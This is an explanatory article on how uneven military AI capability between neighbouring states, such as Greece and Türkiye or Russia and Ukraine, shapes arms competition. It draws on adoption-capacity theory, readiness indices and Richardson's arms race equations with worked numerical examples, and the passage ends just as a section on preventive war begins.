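# Uneven AI capability among neighbouring states and regional arms competition

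## What an AI gap between neighbours is and how it is measured

Neighbouring states differ in the artificial intelligence (AI) they can build, buy and use. This difference is mostly an economic matter between friendly neighbours, but between rivals, such as Greece and Türkiye or Russia and Ukraine, it also affects how each side arms, what it will concede in a negotiation and how safe it feels. The AI involved is often software that sorts drone footage, keeps a drone on its target after the radio link fails, or recommends targets to a commander. A *capability gap* is the difference between what two states can do with such technology. For any particular use of AI, the more capable state is called the leading state and the less capable one the lagging state.

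Purchases are a poor guide to the gap. Suppose two neighbours each buy a thousand identical small attack drones, but only one has years of labelled video from its own frontier, schools that train pilots, and a command system that relays drone sightings to artillery batteries. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, reports that Ukrainian soldiers expect a pilot to need about three months to become even minimally effective with a first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small craft that the pilot steers through its camera. One analyst attributes at least 80 per cent of a mission's success to the pilot's skill. On those estimates, the second state could do little with its drones until it had trained pilots.

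The war between Russia and Ukraine comes close to this experiment. Both countries build millions of drones a year and rely on cheap Chinese parts. Nvidia's Jetson processors, small chips that run AI on board, have been found in both countries' drones, though Russia has to get them through grey-market suppliers. *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari et al., 2026), a student project for the UN's disarmament research institute, adds that both sides use the same low-cost commercial drones and open-source software. But Russia only began collecting battlefield data on a large scale in 2025, including video, telemetry, the outcome of each strike and the performance of individual operators. Russian officials have admitted to being roughly a year and a half to two years behind Ukraine.

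The command software also differs. Russia uses separate programs for separate jobs (Glaz extracts coordinates from drone video, Groza computes artillery fire, ZOV Maps shows units their positions), whereas Western armies prefer one network that joins sensors, commanders and guns. Grantland and colleagues treat Russia's approach as an adaptation to the war, and it may not be a handicap. Ukraine has not always led, either. Its senior commanders at first resisted FPV drones, and later fibre-optic ones, because they looked low-tech, and Russia gained an early advantage while they hesitated.

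### Access, production and adoption

A state's AI capability depends on three things. *Access* means the state can obtain the technology and keep using it, whoever made it. *Domestic production* means its own firms and institutes can make the technology. *Adoption* means an organisation routinely uses the technology, rather than just owning it or holding a licence for it.

A state's ability to produce military technology often differs from its access to what others make. Ukraine makes drones in enormous numbers but cannot make them without Chinese components. Access to software has meanwhile become easier. Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026), who compile the Government AI Readiness Index for the consultancy Oxford Insights, observe that Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen now rival Western ones at a fraction of the development cost. They also expect a clearer division between a few "model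 makers" and many "model takers". Most regional rivals are takers, so they will seldom differ in their ability to train a large model from scratch, but they may differ in their ability to produce drones, sensors and military software.

Adoption is the hardest part to see from outside, largely because of data. *The Very Long Game*, a comparative study of defence AI in 25 countries, found that all of them describe data as their most important strategic asset. But the methods they are copying were developed by consumer companies, whose users freely hand over data in exchange for a service. Armed forces have little data, and what they have describes past operations. Buying a finished system from abroad does not solve this problem. Science|Business, a news service on research policy, reports doubts about how well a military system trained only on Chinese data would perform against anything else.

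### Modernisation and competition

In a *security dilemma*, one state's efforts to protect itself make another less safe, and the other responds. This can happen even if neither wants a war. The Diplomat's *Arms Race* (2013) uses this logic to explain the textbook arms races, the battleship race before the First World War and the nuclear delivery race of the Cold War.

States buy weapons for many other reasons, and scholars have never quite agreed on what counts as an arms race. *Arms Acquisition, Defence Spending and the Security Dilemma in East Asia* quotes a demanding definition, under which the parties must see themselves as adversaries, improve their arms rapidly, and shape their forces in light of the others' past, current and probable future actions. Barry Buzan and Eric Herring prefer a continuum. As The Diplomat (2016) summarises them, an "arms dynamic" covers every pressure that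 makes states acquire forces or change the ones they have. Its most extreme form is an arms race, and its least intense is ordinary maintenance of the military status quo. The strategist Colin Gray repudiated his own 1971 paper and denied that arms races exist at all.

The useful test of arms competition is whether one side's effort responds to the other's. The Philippines bought a dozen South Korean fighter jets, but it had retired its last working fighter in 2005, according to East Asia Forum's *Is Southeast Asia really in an arms race?* (2018), so the purchase looks more like replacement than escalation. AMTI, a research programme on maritime Asia, applies a similar test to Malaysia, the Philippines and Vietnam and concludes that none of them is trying to equal or surpass China, or one another. Still, much of what states do falls between arms competition and maintaining the status quo,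 and East Asia Forum judges that the region's purchases go beyond the status quo.

*Arms-race-like competition* is rivalry in which each side's effort responds to the other's, including effort on things other than weapons, such as computing centres or training programmes. Using the term does not imply that there is an AI arms race. Paul Scharre argues in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that there is none, but that military competition in AI is still dangerous.

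Applying the test takes care because a single purchase can have two motives. Greece is spending €25 billion over a decade to overhaul its forces, including with drones and AI-powered missile systems. According to The Independent's *Greece vows to spend $27B on armed forces overhaul*, the air defence system at the centre of the plan is aimed primarily at tensions with Türkiye, which makes it a response to a neighbour. But when Greece tried out its own drones in November 2025, AP's *As NATO pushes for faster innovation, drones flood a test battlefield* described the exercise as part of a NATO-wide effort, and Türkiye is also a NATO member. Both descriptions are probably correct. Weighing them requires looking at the purpose officials state, whether the timing follows the neighbour's moves, and whether the equipment is suited to countering that neighbour's weapons in particular.

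### Money and organisation

The best-known account of who gains from a new way of fighting is adoption-capacity theory, which the political scientist Michael Horowitz sets out in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). It holds that a state needs both the money to buy or build the technology and the internal capacity to change how it recruits, trains and operates. How far an innovation spreads and whom it favours depend on how demanding these two requirements are.

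On this reasoning, if an innovation is cheap and fits existing habits, every state adopts it and any lead is short. If it is expensive but familiar, rich states acquire it and poorer ones look for an ally that has it. If it is cheap but disruptive, a poorer state with a flexible force can overtake a richer one whose officers built their careers on the old methods. If it is both expensive and disruptive, few states manage to adopt it, and the leader can stay ahead for a long time.

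AI falls into more than one of these categories. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells an AI guidance module for $300 a drone. Steckler cites a finding from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their target from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent, although the strikes remain imprecise. Nearly any state can afford such a module, but some may lack the pilots, frequency management and supply of batteries to use it. A *decision-support system*, software that analyses data and recommends actions to a human commander, can cost far more. The Pentagon's contract for the Maven Smart System, which identifies and ranks targets, had reached about $1.3 billion by May 2025, according to Vision of Humanity's *How AI is transforming conflict and peace*. If Horowitz is right, a gap between neighbours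 in cheap drone autonomy should depend much more on organisation than on wealth, while a gap in large command systems should depend on both.

The theory also has a measurement problem, because organisational capacity is harder to count than money. In an exchange published by H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for security scholars, Andrea and Mauro Gilli debated with Horowitz whether an organisation's size is a fair test of the theory, and Horowitz argued that it is not. Without an agreed measure of capacity, one can explain any failed adoption afterwards by saying that capacity was missing. In the doctoral dissertation *Innovating in War*, Rafael Lopez points out that scholars have explained the decision to adopt far more often than what happens next. Lopez proposes looking at whether a special-purpose body inside the military leads the work.

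### How a rich army fails to adopt

In a study the Carnegie Endowment published in August 2026, Steckler examines why the United States finds it so hard to adopt autonomous drones, despite having about $1 trillion in defence appropriations in 2026 and access to the world's best technology. The study draws on Steckler's service as a US Army aviation officer and on interviews with officials, engineers and Ukrainian soldiers. Steckler identifies eight bottlenecks: technical problems, cultural inertia, bureaucratic processes, political obstacles, industrial challenges, testing and evaluation, integration, and human oversight.

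The Army's attempt to pair Apache helicopters with Shadow drones went badly mainly because of problems with culture and integration. An early experiment in Iraq in 2006 had gone well, and the brigade's commander recalled that teaming manned and unmanned aircraft raised mission success from 80 per cent to as much as 95. When the Army revived the idea in 2014, it treated the drone as an extra sensor for helicopter pilots. The Shadow was slow to launch, could not fly in some weather that the Apache could, and gave busy crews more to troubleshoot. Units began deploying without it. In 2021 the Army still named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for its commitment to the pairing, and it continued the programme until 2025, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars.

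The Replicator Initiative of 2023 faced different obstacles. It was meant to deliver several thousand autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, but by the August 2025 deadline it had delivered hundreds. Most were Switchblades, a munition that costs about $100,000, while Ukraine's expendable drones cost under $1,000. The money came through the individual services, which insisted on their existing contracts. A committee of the services chose the aircraft. One office managed the Switchblade's airframe and another its warhead. American factories could not produce drones in bulk without Chinese parts, and early tests had not prepared the Switchblade for the jamming it faced in Ukraine. Units received the new systems without new doctrine for using them.

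Some bottlenecks lie outside the programme offices. The best object-detection models lose roughly 30 per cent of their performance when they run on processors small enough for a drone. For over a decade, Congress has stopped the Air Force from retiring an ageing surveillance drone and spending the money on a better one. A human must also approve strikes, and pilots recall waiting five minutes for clearance in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s.

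Against all this stands Maven, which the same military adopted with considerable success, at least in the narrow sense. An intelligence official told a reporter that computer vision had lifted the number of targets processed from under a hundred a day to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's language model Claude lifted it to 5,000. Software that speeds up work a headquarters already does meets less resistance than a machine that changes how units fight. (Steckler doubts that faster targeting has brought the United States much strategic benefit in Iran, which is a separate question.)

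The American case may not fully apply to regional rivals, because the United States fights its wars far from home, and a state with an adversary across the border has a stronger reason to adopt AI quickly. Steckler expects that a war for survival would lower most of the eight barriers, though not all. Ukraine cut its approval time for unmanned systems from one or two years before 2022 to as little as two weeks, but only after the invasion. Neighbours still at peace seem more likely to follow the American pattern, in which a military gets access to AI when the contract is signed but takes years to adopt it, if it does so at all.

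### What the measures count

Analysts can measure an AI gap in several ways, and their choice can change how large the gap appears. *AI and Arms Races*, published by the transatlantic think tank CEPA, argues that there are so many statistics, and so little agreement about them, that "an artful selection can present whatever story one wants."

Readiness indices have the widest coverage. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) compares six of the main ones, none of which lists the armed forces among its key dimensions. The Oxford Insights index ranks 195 countries on 69 indicators in six pillars, assessing the extent to which a government can harness AI to benefit the public. The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index covers digital infrastructure, human capital and labour policy, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. Its 2023 scores put France (0.698)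 ahead of China (0.635). *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) stresses that this ranking measures preparedness to adopt AI, not leadership in invention. France may well be better prepared to adopt AI, but the scores do not show that it has the stronger military AI.

Science|Business reports that a set of country studies on defence AI found no correlation between how digitised a state is and how digitised its army is. Armed forces can be unwilling to adopt the technology even when it is available.

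Trackers of military programmes cover relevant activity but mostly record whether something exists. The *Global Military AI Tracker* (2026) follows 73 countries, excluding the United States and China, and lists their deals with AI developers, narrower suppliers, domestic programmes and official strategies. It finds documented military AI activity in all 73, so users have to read the individual deals to find a gap between countries. These deals vary widely, because a developer's technology counts whether a military has deployed it or it is merely "credibly positioned for use". The tracker relies on announcements, journalism and think-tank research, so it misses secret programmes. *The Very Long Game* goes deeper, with chapters on how each country thinks about, develops, organises, funds, fields and trains for defence AI. Its summary warns that treating one project as a national focus can inflate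 its importance. The studies also date from late 2023 and early 2024, which makes them old for this field.

Spending is an imperfect measure of an AI gap because defence budgets seldom show how much goes to AI, and a dollar buys very different amounts in different places. A Ukrainian drone maker told Steckler that its average worker earns $500 a month, about a tenth of the American figure. One manufacturer said that building drones in the United States, where weapons may not contain Chinese components, costs "literally 100 times more". Comparing expenditure therefore makes the country with higher production costs look stronger. Replicator also showed that a budget reveals little about what reaches the troops.

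The remaining measure is observed use. Vision of Humanity, a publication of the Institute for Economics and Peace, counts 364 drone strike events worldwide in 2018 and more than 42,000 in 2025. Ukraine accounts for almost half of the events over the whole period and Russia for 30.6 per cent, though it is unclear whether these shares refer to the attacker or to the place attacked. Use is the best evidence that a force has adopted a technology, but only wars and large exercises produce such evidence, and a strike count includes drones with no AI on board.

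### Greece and Türkiye by two measures

*The Very Long Game* classes Greece and Türkiye among the neighbouring pairs whose interest in defence AI comes from a perceived threat. Greece ranks 42nd on the Oxford Insights index and Türkiye 53rd, and the index's pillar scores show which areas account for the difference.

| Pillar | Greece | Türkiye | Greek lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy capacity | 76.50 | 77.00 | −0.50 |
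| AI infrastructure | 52.39 | 52.76 | −0.37 |
| Governance | 75.53 | 68.18 | +7.35 |
| Public sector adoption | 78.76 | 77.59 | +1.17 |
| Development and diffusion | 41.50 | 45.70 | −4.20 |
| Resilience | 62.47 | 47.27 | +15.20 |

Greece owes its position almost entirely to governance and to resilience, the pillar that covers managing the social, economic and security risks of AI. Türkiye leads on development and diffusion, which covers the AI industry and its skilled workers. The ranks are rather unreliable. Oxford Insights withdrew its first version of the 2025 index because of incorrect scores, and *Türkiye strengthens global AI readiness ranking* (Shiraliyeva, 2026) still gave Türkiye's rank as 48th in mid-January. However, OECD data also show Greece ahead in civilian government. The OECD's Digital Government Index for 2025 gives Greece 0.71, just above the average of 0.70, and OECD figures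 for Türkiye show 0.58.

Ranking the two countries by observed use reverses the order and puts Türkiye years ahead of Greece. Türkiye's Bayraktar TB2 drone has seen combat in Ukraine, Nagorno-Karabakh, Syria, northern Iraq and Libya, according to the German research institute SWP, and in Nagorno-Karabakh it turned the fighting in Azerbaijan's favour. Greece, which has long relied on imports, first tested a broad range of home-built drones in a full tactical exercise in November 2025.

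The second measure is also weak because the TB2 is primarily a drone rather than an AI system, and its record in Ukraine and Azerbaijan reflects the skill of other countries' crews as well as Turkish engineering. Brookings' *Turkey, Italy, and Europe's defense industrial future* provides more direct evidence, finding that several European allies are looking to Turkish firms as partners in unmanned systems and battlefield autonomy. The Greek institute RIEAS, citing Turkish authorities, puts Türkiye's 2024 defence and aerospace exports at about $7.1–7.2 billion, which is further evidence of Turkish capability, at least in production.

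The index is the better guide to whether Greek citizens will get better public services from AI. It is close to useless for judging the military balance in the Aegean, and Greek policy has responded to the other gap. After the exercise, Greece signed development contracts with local drone companies under the coordination of its defence innovation centre. TurDef's *Greece launches drone push to narrow UAV gap with Türkiye* presents the contracts as an attempt to catch up, a view that suits a Turkish defence outlet.

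## How one state's gain prompts its neighbour to match it

Greek officials could watch Türkiye's TB2 drone in use in five conflicts before they signed drone contracts of their own. Matching usually begins with a programme that a neighbour can see. The neighbour's planners then have to estimate how large the programme is and what it is for. They tend to plan for the worst case that the evidence allows, because they know that underestimating a rival may lose them territory, which is worse than wasting money by overestimating it.

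Their estimate becomes a budget request and, if the request succeeds, the money buys equipment, software and training over the following months or years. The first state now sees its neighbour arming. Its leaders may sincerely regard their own programme as defensive, which makes it hard for them to see the neighbour's spending as a response to it. They make their own worst-case estimate, and the sequence starts again.

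Before the First World War, Britain had a fixed rule for responding to rival navies, aiming to keep a fleet as large as the next two largest combined (Smith, 2020, *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*). Most responses are less mechanical, and many differ in kind from what prompted them. Castle builders and the makers of siege equipment, for example, competed for centuries by building different things. Similarly, a state may respond to a neighbour's better drones by buying jammers.

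The sequence can also stop early. Huang, in *Will China's embrace of military AI trigger a new arms race?*, reported analysts' warnings that China's neighbours might try to catch up with the "intelligent military" that President Xi Jinping called for in 2017. But AMTI's finding that Malaysia, the Philippines and Vietnam are not trying to equal China in arms suggests that a neighbour may be too far behind to try. Arming can still be a rational choice, even for a state that expects its rival to arm in return, according to the political scientist Charles Glaser, whose work *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* discusses. In other situations, he holds, restraint would serve the state better.

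### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, began to describe the causes of war in equations while serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War. Richardson's model of an arms race has one equation for each state:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

- x and y are the two states' levels of arms, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which those levels change.
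- k and l measure reaction, meaning how strongly each state responds to every unit of arms the other holds. Martynyuk, Stamov and Stamova (2025), in *Novel estimates of the impact of hostility on the equilibrium stability*, describe them as mutual fear.
- a and b measure restraint. The more arms a state already has, the more the expense and effort hold it back. Richardson called this fatigue.
- g and h cover everything that does not depend on either side's arms. Richardson called them grievances. A positive value stands for distrust that would persist even if both states disarmed, and a negative value for good will.

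The arms levels stop changing when both rates are zero. Solving the two equations for that point gives x = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl) and y = (ah + lg)/(ab − kl).

The states will settle there only if ab is greater than kl, meaning that restraint outweighs reaction. To see why, suppose the second state adds one unit. The first state's resting level then rises by k/a units, and the second state responds to that rise by adding (k/a) × (l/b) units. If this product is less than one, each round of responses is smaller than the last and the process dies out. If it is one or more, the responses never shrink, and when both grievances are positive, both sides' arms grow without limit. Richardson thought this could lead to war, though Smith remarks that it could in principle lead to bankruptcy instead.

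"Stable" here means only that arms levels stop changing, and they can stop at levels that leave both states very frightened.

### Cheaper access for the lagging state

This example applies the model to a capability gap, using invented numbers. Let x be the leading state's AI effort and y the lagging state's, where one unit might be a drone company with its software and trained crews. Suppose k = 0.2, a = 0.4, g = 4.8, l = 0.4, b = 0.8 and h = 1.2.

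The lagging state reacts twice as strongly as the leading one (0.4 against 0.2). The biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs gave a reason to expect this: a rabbit chased by a fox has more at stake than the fox, which loses only its dinner if it fails. The cost of each unit also weighs more on the lagging state (0.8 against 0.4). The leading state has a stronger motive to arm independently of its neighbour, perhaps because it has other enemies or a domestic arms industry.

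Here ab (0.32) exceeds kl (0.08), so the leading state settles at 17 and the lagging state at 10. If neither reacted to the other, they would settle at 12 and 1.5. Responding to its neighbour therefore accounts for most of the lagging state's effort but less than a third of the leading state's.

Suppose access becomes cheaper for the lagging state, perhaps because a supplier lets it pay by the task, and b falls to 0.5. If the leading state did nothing, the lagging state would rise from 10 to 16. But the leading state responds by rising to 20, which takes the lagging state to 18.4. The responses continue in shrinking steps until the leading state settles at 22 and the lagging state at 20. The gap has narrowed from 7 units to 2, while total effort has risen from 27 to 42.

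| Lagging state's restraint (b) | Leading state | Lagging state | Leading state's margin | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 17 | 10 | 7 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 22 | 20 | 2 | 42 |
| 0.45 | 24 | 24 | 0 | 48 |
| 0.3 | 42 | 60 | −18 | 102 |
| 0.2 or below | no stable level | no stable level | – | – |

When b is below 0.45, the lagging state overtakes its neighbour, and when b is 0.2 or lower, there is no level at which the two would stop. Settling also takes longer as b falls. If the coefficients are yearly rates, the slower part of the adjustment takes about 2.7 years to get halfway at b = 0.8 and about 4.3 years at b = 0.5.

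The lagging state does not necessarily spend more money. In this example, its effort doubles from 10 units to 20, so if the price of a unit has fallen by half, its spending is unchanged. The leading state's price has not fallen, so it spends more to buy five extra units and still ends up with a smaller lead.

The result also depends on what each state reacts to. Lecture notes from Florida State University present a variant in which a state responds to the difference between the two arsenals rather than to the size of its rival's. In this version the arsenals always reach a stable level, because a state that only wants to catch up stops adding arms once it has done so. Richardson thought the variant inadequate as a description because arms races do occur, but he had no doubt that this kind of rivalry has some effect.

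### What the equations leave out

The example treats b as a measure of cost, but Smith points out that it could also represent the speed at which a state moves towards a target it has already chosen, or bureaucratic inertia. On either reading, there is no particular reason for a cheaper subscription to lower b. The argument about cheap access would then no longer follow from the equations, even though they would look the same.

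The model has no budget limit, although economists often add one based on national income. It also assumes that governments act without foresight. Richardson said that it describes what people would do "if they did not stop to think", but a government that does think ahead may hold back because it expects its neighbour to respond. The equations also don't include a decision to go to war.

Two states that would settle on their own may not settle once a third is involved. If three identical neighbours each have a restraint of 1 and a reaction of 0.6 to each of the others, any two of them alone would settle, since 0.6 × 0.6 is well below 1. All three together would not, because each would face 1.2 units of pressure for every unit that each of its neighbours holds, which exceeds its restraint of 1. Considering only two states is therefore a serious limitation in regions where a state has more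 than one rival.

Some scholars reject the idea of action and reaction altogether. Dieter Senghaas argued that research on the history of individual weapons makes it "highly dubious, if not completely false", and that states arm mainly for domestic reasons. Richardson's model can include those reasons in the constants g and h, but if they account for most of the arming, the terms for each state's reaction to the other explain little.

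Richardson's approach implicitly assumes constant or declining returns, but some technologies become more productive as their use grows. Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator argued in 1999 that such increasing returns should mean the end of his approach. With increasing returns there can be several resting points, some high and some low, and an arms control agreement might move a pair of states from one to another. The dominant state also becomes more dominant in its chosen technology, which encourages weaker states to choose a different one. Military software may well have increasing returns, since it is expensive to write and nearly free to copy, although the crews who use it still need training one by one.

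### What changes when the capability is software

In Richardson's model, each state knows how many arms its rivals have. Planners can get nearly accurate counts of ships and tanks, which they can photograph. Scharre told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 that algorithms are much harder to compare. A state that sees its neighbour has three times as many aircraft has a reason to avoid a war, but it has no good way to find out without fighting whose swarming software is better.

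If each state in the example above assumes that its rival has 50% more than it really has, each reacts to the inflated figure, which is equivalent to raising k to 0.3 and l to 0.6. With the other values unchanged, the states settle at 30 and 24 instead of 17 and 10. If each assumes that the other has double the real amount, ab equals kl and there is no stable level. In both cases, the only change is that planners have become more pessimistic, while grievances and equipment prices have stayed the same.

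Secrecy can also weaken competition, because a state does not respond to what it does not notice. If each state sees only half of the other's effort, they settle at 13.2 and 4.8. When a state cannot see its neighbour's effort clearly, its response depends on what its planners assume, and worst-case planning leads them to assume more. A state that wants to deter its neighbour also has a reason to exaggerate what its software can do.

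AI can meanwhile make other forces easier to see. Scharre gives two examples from the war in Ukraine. In the months before Russia invaded, satellite imagery and other intelligence gave the United States a clear view of the preparations. Since then, drones over the front lines have made it very hard to gather troops for an assault unnoticed. A neighbour may therefore know less about the software that directs a rival's brigades, even as it knows more than ever about the brigades themselves.

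Fast software updates add to the uncertainty. A neighbour can watch a shipyard spend years building a warship. A new version of a targeting program can reach every suitably equipped unit within days, so an intelligence estimate may be out of date before it reaches a minister. But in Richardson's model, speed alone does not make competition unstable. If a state does everything twice as fast, its reaction, restraint and grievance terms all double, and the resting point and stability condition stay the same. The two states reach the resting point sooner, which leaves less time for diplomacy.

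Updates are also quick only after an organisation has adopted the system. This slows the lagging state, which can download a model in an afternoon but will still lack the habits of an army that has used one for three years.

Civilian and military AI work overlap, so it is unclear what a neighbour should count as military capability. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* compares AI to electricity and the combustion engine, which had uses in nearly every industry. According to CEPA, profit drives innovation in AI, and the leading companies are not building weapons. A new data centre might serve hospitals, banks, an intelligence agency or all three. A neighbour that counts it as military may respond to a programme that never threatened it, while one that counts only what the defence ministry buys will miss engineers and computing power that the ministry could call on in a crisis. Limiting weapons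 would not remove this ambiguity, because the neighbour is worried about what the civilian economy could become.

### Faster targeting and larger stockpiles

A state can also respond to AI by buying more weapons that contain no AI. In *How AI-enabled Targeting Could Intensify Global Arms Competition* (Australian Institute of International Affairs, 2026), Nimra Javed argues that software that finds targets faster will push states to hold more missiles and drones. A decision-support system identifies more targets, but this is useless without weapons to strike them. The software also produces new target lists after each wave of strikes, so a campaign can keep up its pace and both sides lose equipment faster. States that expect such a war will want larger stocks and factories that can replenish them.

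Javed's main example is the American war against Iran. According to the White House, US forces struck 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. They reportedly hit more targets in the first four days than in six months against Islamic State. The Navy has since asked for Tomahawk cruise missile production to increase by 1,200 per cent. Javed concedes that there is no evidence that decision-support software caused the higher demand for missiles.

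That concession seriously weakens the argument. A long air campaign against a big, well-armed state might have used up the munitions stockpiles even without AI. Islamic State is a poor baseline because it had no national air defence network or arms industry to bomb. Isolating the software's effect would require comparing similar campaigns with and without it, and no such pair exists.

The figures also suggest a limit to how far faster targeting can speed up the use of weapons. If Maven can process 5,000 targets a day, as an intelligence official claimed, it could get through 13,000 in less than three days, but American forces took 38 days to strike that many. Once there are more targets than weapons to strike them, adding targets cannot use up the weapons any faster. A longer list can still make commanders feel short of missiles. This part of Javed's case seems the most convincing, because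 stockpiling decisions depend on what planners think they will need.

Other uses of AI save munitions. By the estimates Steckler cites, a force would need 50 to 100 drones to get ten to their targets without AI-assisted navigation, and 13 to 15 with it. At the midpoints of those estimates, the success rate rises fivefold, so the force could attack up to five times as many targets without using more drones. The stockpile argument is therefore stronger for expensive missiles that already hit reliably than for cheap drones that mostly miss.

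Javed also extends the argument to nuclear forces, where it does not depend on how fast a war uses up weapons. If a state fears that its rival's software can find its mobile launchers and communication sites, it will struggle to decide how many launchers, decoys and warheads are enough. The pressure is greatest on states with small arsenals, which have the least to spare. They would be responding directly to the quality of their rival's software, which they can hardly observe.

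### Do neighbours match each other's spending?

Richardson tested the model on the military spending of the two European alliances between 1908 and 1914. Spending grew exponentially, as the unstable version of the model predicts. But Smith explains that this is weak evidence that the alliances were reacting to each other, because a powerful arms industry in each country could produce the same growth, and so could a common response to some third country.

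Later researchers estimated the equations directly, looking for a significant effect of one state's arms on the other's. A 2007 survey by Smith and Paul Dunne found limited evidence of stable equations of this type. The strongest example was India and Pakistan, whose military spending followed a fairly steady pattern of action and reaction from 1962 to 1997. That pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both went nuclear.

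Studies that pool many countries find stronger effects. Using global data for 1960–99, Collier and Hoeffler find in *Military expenditure* that a country's military spending depends strongly on its neighbours'. They estimate an "arms race multiplier" that more than doubles one country's initial increase, both in that country and in its neighbour. In the invented example above, the equivalent multiplier for the leading state is only 1.33, rising to 1.67 after access becomes cheaper. A multiplier of two would mean that half of a country's total increase results from its neighbour's reply. Collier and Hoeffler therefore call military spending a regional public bad, and they find no offsetting reduction in rebellions.

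Goldsmith's *Arms racing in 'space'* models the influence of location and distance and reports much more robust evidence of arms racing than earlier work had found. Its data cover about 120 countries but only the year 1991, so they can show that neighbours carry similar military burdens but not which state moved first. *Is Geopolitical Risk a Reason or Excuse for Bigger Military Expenditures?* (2024) examines timing by testing whether past changes in one series help to predict another. It finds that military spending and geopolitical risk can each affect the other, and attributes this partly to neighbours feeling more threatened when a state spends more.

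These results can be reconciled. Neighbours probably respond to one another on average, but the strength of the response varies between pairs and over time, so an equation with fixed coefficients fits few pairs for long. All of the studies measure total military spending, so none shows that neighbours match each other in AI.

Whether matching leads to war is a separate question. Richardson noted that historians mentioned an arms race in only 10 of 84 wars between 1820 and 1929. Many later studies began with disputes that had already broken out, so they left out every case in which arming had deterred one. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison's *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (2005) avoided this problem by identifying arms races among strategic rivals from 1816 to 1993, whether or not a dispute followed. It found that arms races made both disputes and war more likely, with no sign of deterrence.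 Hostility might explain both the arming and the fighting, so the study also modelled the outbreak of a dispute and its escalation to war as separate processes, and the association remained. This is a reason to take matching seriously, though the study covered conventional arms and nearly all its cases predate military AI.

### Who acquires drones, and why

Drones are the closest thing to military AI that researchers have counted systematically. *Droning On* (Fuhrmann and Horowitz, 2017) presented the first such dataset of their spread and found that states with territorial disputes or terrorism were more likely to seek them, as one would expect if neighbours were racing. But threats explained only part of the pattern. Democracies and autocracies were both more likely than mixed regimes to develop armed drone programmes, and a state's technological capacity strongly predicted whether it would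 obtain the most sophisticated drones.

A second study, *Who's prone to drone?* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022), tracked countries from 1994 to 2019 and looked only at armed drones. Security threats were again not the only cause, as states that sought status were also more likely to pursue armed drones. The political system had no significant effect before 2011, but from 2011 to 2019 non-democracies were significantly more likely to pursue and obtain them. The study attributes the shift to China's entry into the export market, which made drones easier to get for states that Western suppliers had tended to turn away.

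*China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2020) reports that only the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel had armed drones before 2011, and that 18 more countries obtained them between 2011 and 2019. Dozens of states already had enemies before 2011, so the biggest change was that a supplier had become willing to sell them armed drones.

In Richardson's terms, a new supplier lowered b for one group of states, and their holdings rose. This is the first half of the worked example, but the second half, in which the neighbour responds, is harder to find in these studies. A state in a territorial dispute has a reason to buy drones whether or not its opponent has any, so a link between disputes and purchases is consistent with an arms race but does not show that one occurred. A better test would be whether a state becomes more likely to acquire drones in the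 years after its rival does, and whether that effect remains after controlling for the new supplier. The results are also difficult to apply to AI because the armed drones of 1994–2019 were mostly remote-controlled aircraft.

### Is AI spending large enough for a race?

Scharre objects to the phrase "AI arms race" on the grounds that military spending on AI is too small. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race as abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more states, driven by their rivalry. Normal growth is 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, while growth in an arms race exceeds 10 per cent and can reach 20 to 25. Scharre cites an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, or about 0.7 per cent of its budget. In the 2025 interview, Scharre put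 the share at roughly 1 per cent.

As an argument about total military spending, this is hard to answer. For AI alone to lift the growth of a $700 billion budget from 5 to 10 per cent, spending on it would have had to rise from $5 billion to about $40 billion in a single year. World figures point the same way. Javed reports that global military spending grew by 41 per cent over the past decade, which sounds alarming but works out at about 3.5 per cent a year, slightly below Wallace's normal rate. (A world total can of course hide a few pairs of neighbours that are arming very quickly.)

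The objection is less persuasive as an argument about AI itself, because Wallace's test concerns growth and a share of the budget measures size. A programme can double every year and still be a tiny part of the total. If the two American estimates count the same things, which is doubtful, a rise from 0.7 to 1 per cent over five years means AI spending grew about 7 per cent a year faster than the budget as a whole. That would be fast, and possibly above Wallace's threshold.

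Budget share is also a poor guide to the military effect of a technology that can be very cheap. At $300 each, guidance modules for 100,000 drones would cost $30 million, a trivial sum for most defence ministries, yet they could make a large difference at the front. The evidence also comes from the United States, and two neighbours with small budgets and an active border dispute might devote much larger shares to AI, or get more from the same share.

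Wallace's definition of an arms race also requires the states to have roughly comparable capabilities, so it would exclude neighbours separated by a wide gap, however hard the lagging state was trying to catch up. This is a good reason to avoid the label. Scharre considers "security dilemma" more accurate. In this view, a state might respond to its rival's faster, more automated forces by automating its own, and both could end up with less control over a war without any unusual rise in spending.

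Officials still talk of a race. Lawfare quotes the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, as saying of military AI that "speed wins". Scharre prefers the term "adoption competition", in which the advantage goes to the organisation that learns to use the technology. A neighbour that accepted this description would still respond to its rival's progress, but it would put more of its effort into training, experiments and reorganisation, which hardly show up in a defence budget.

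## How an expected change in the gap tempts states to strike early or cut corners

A state that expects its neighbour to gain on it can arm, or it can attack while it still has the better chance of winning. Political scientists call a war begun for this second reason a *preventive war*. In a pre-emptive war, by contrast, a state strikes because whoever strikes first gains a large advantage. The historian A. J. P. Taylor wrote that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 "started as a preventive war, not a war of conquest."

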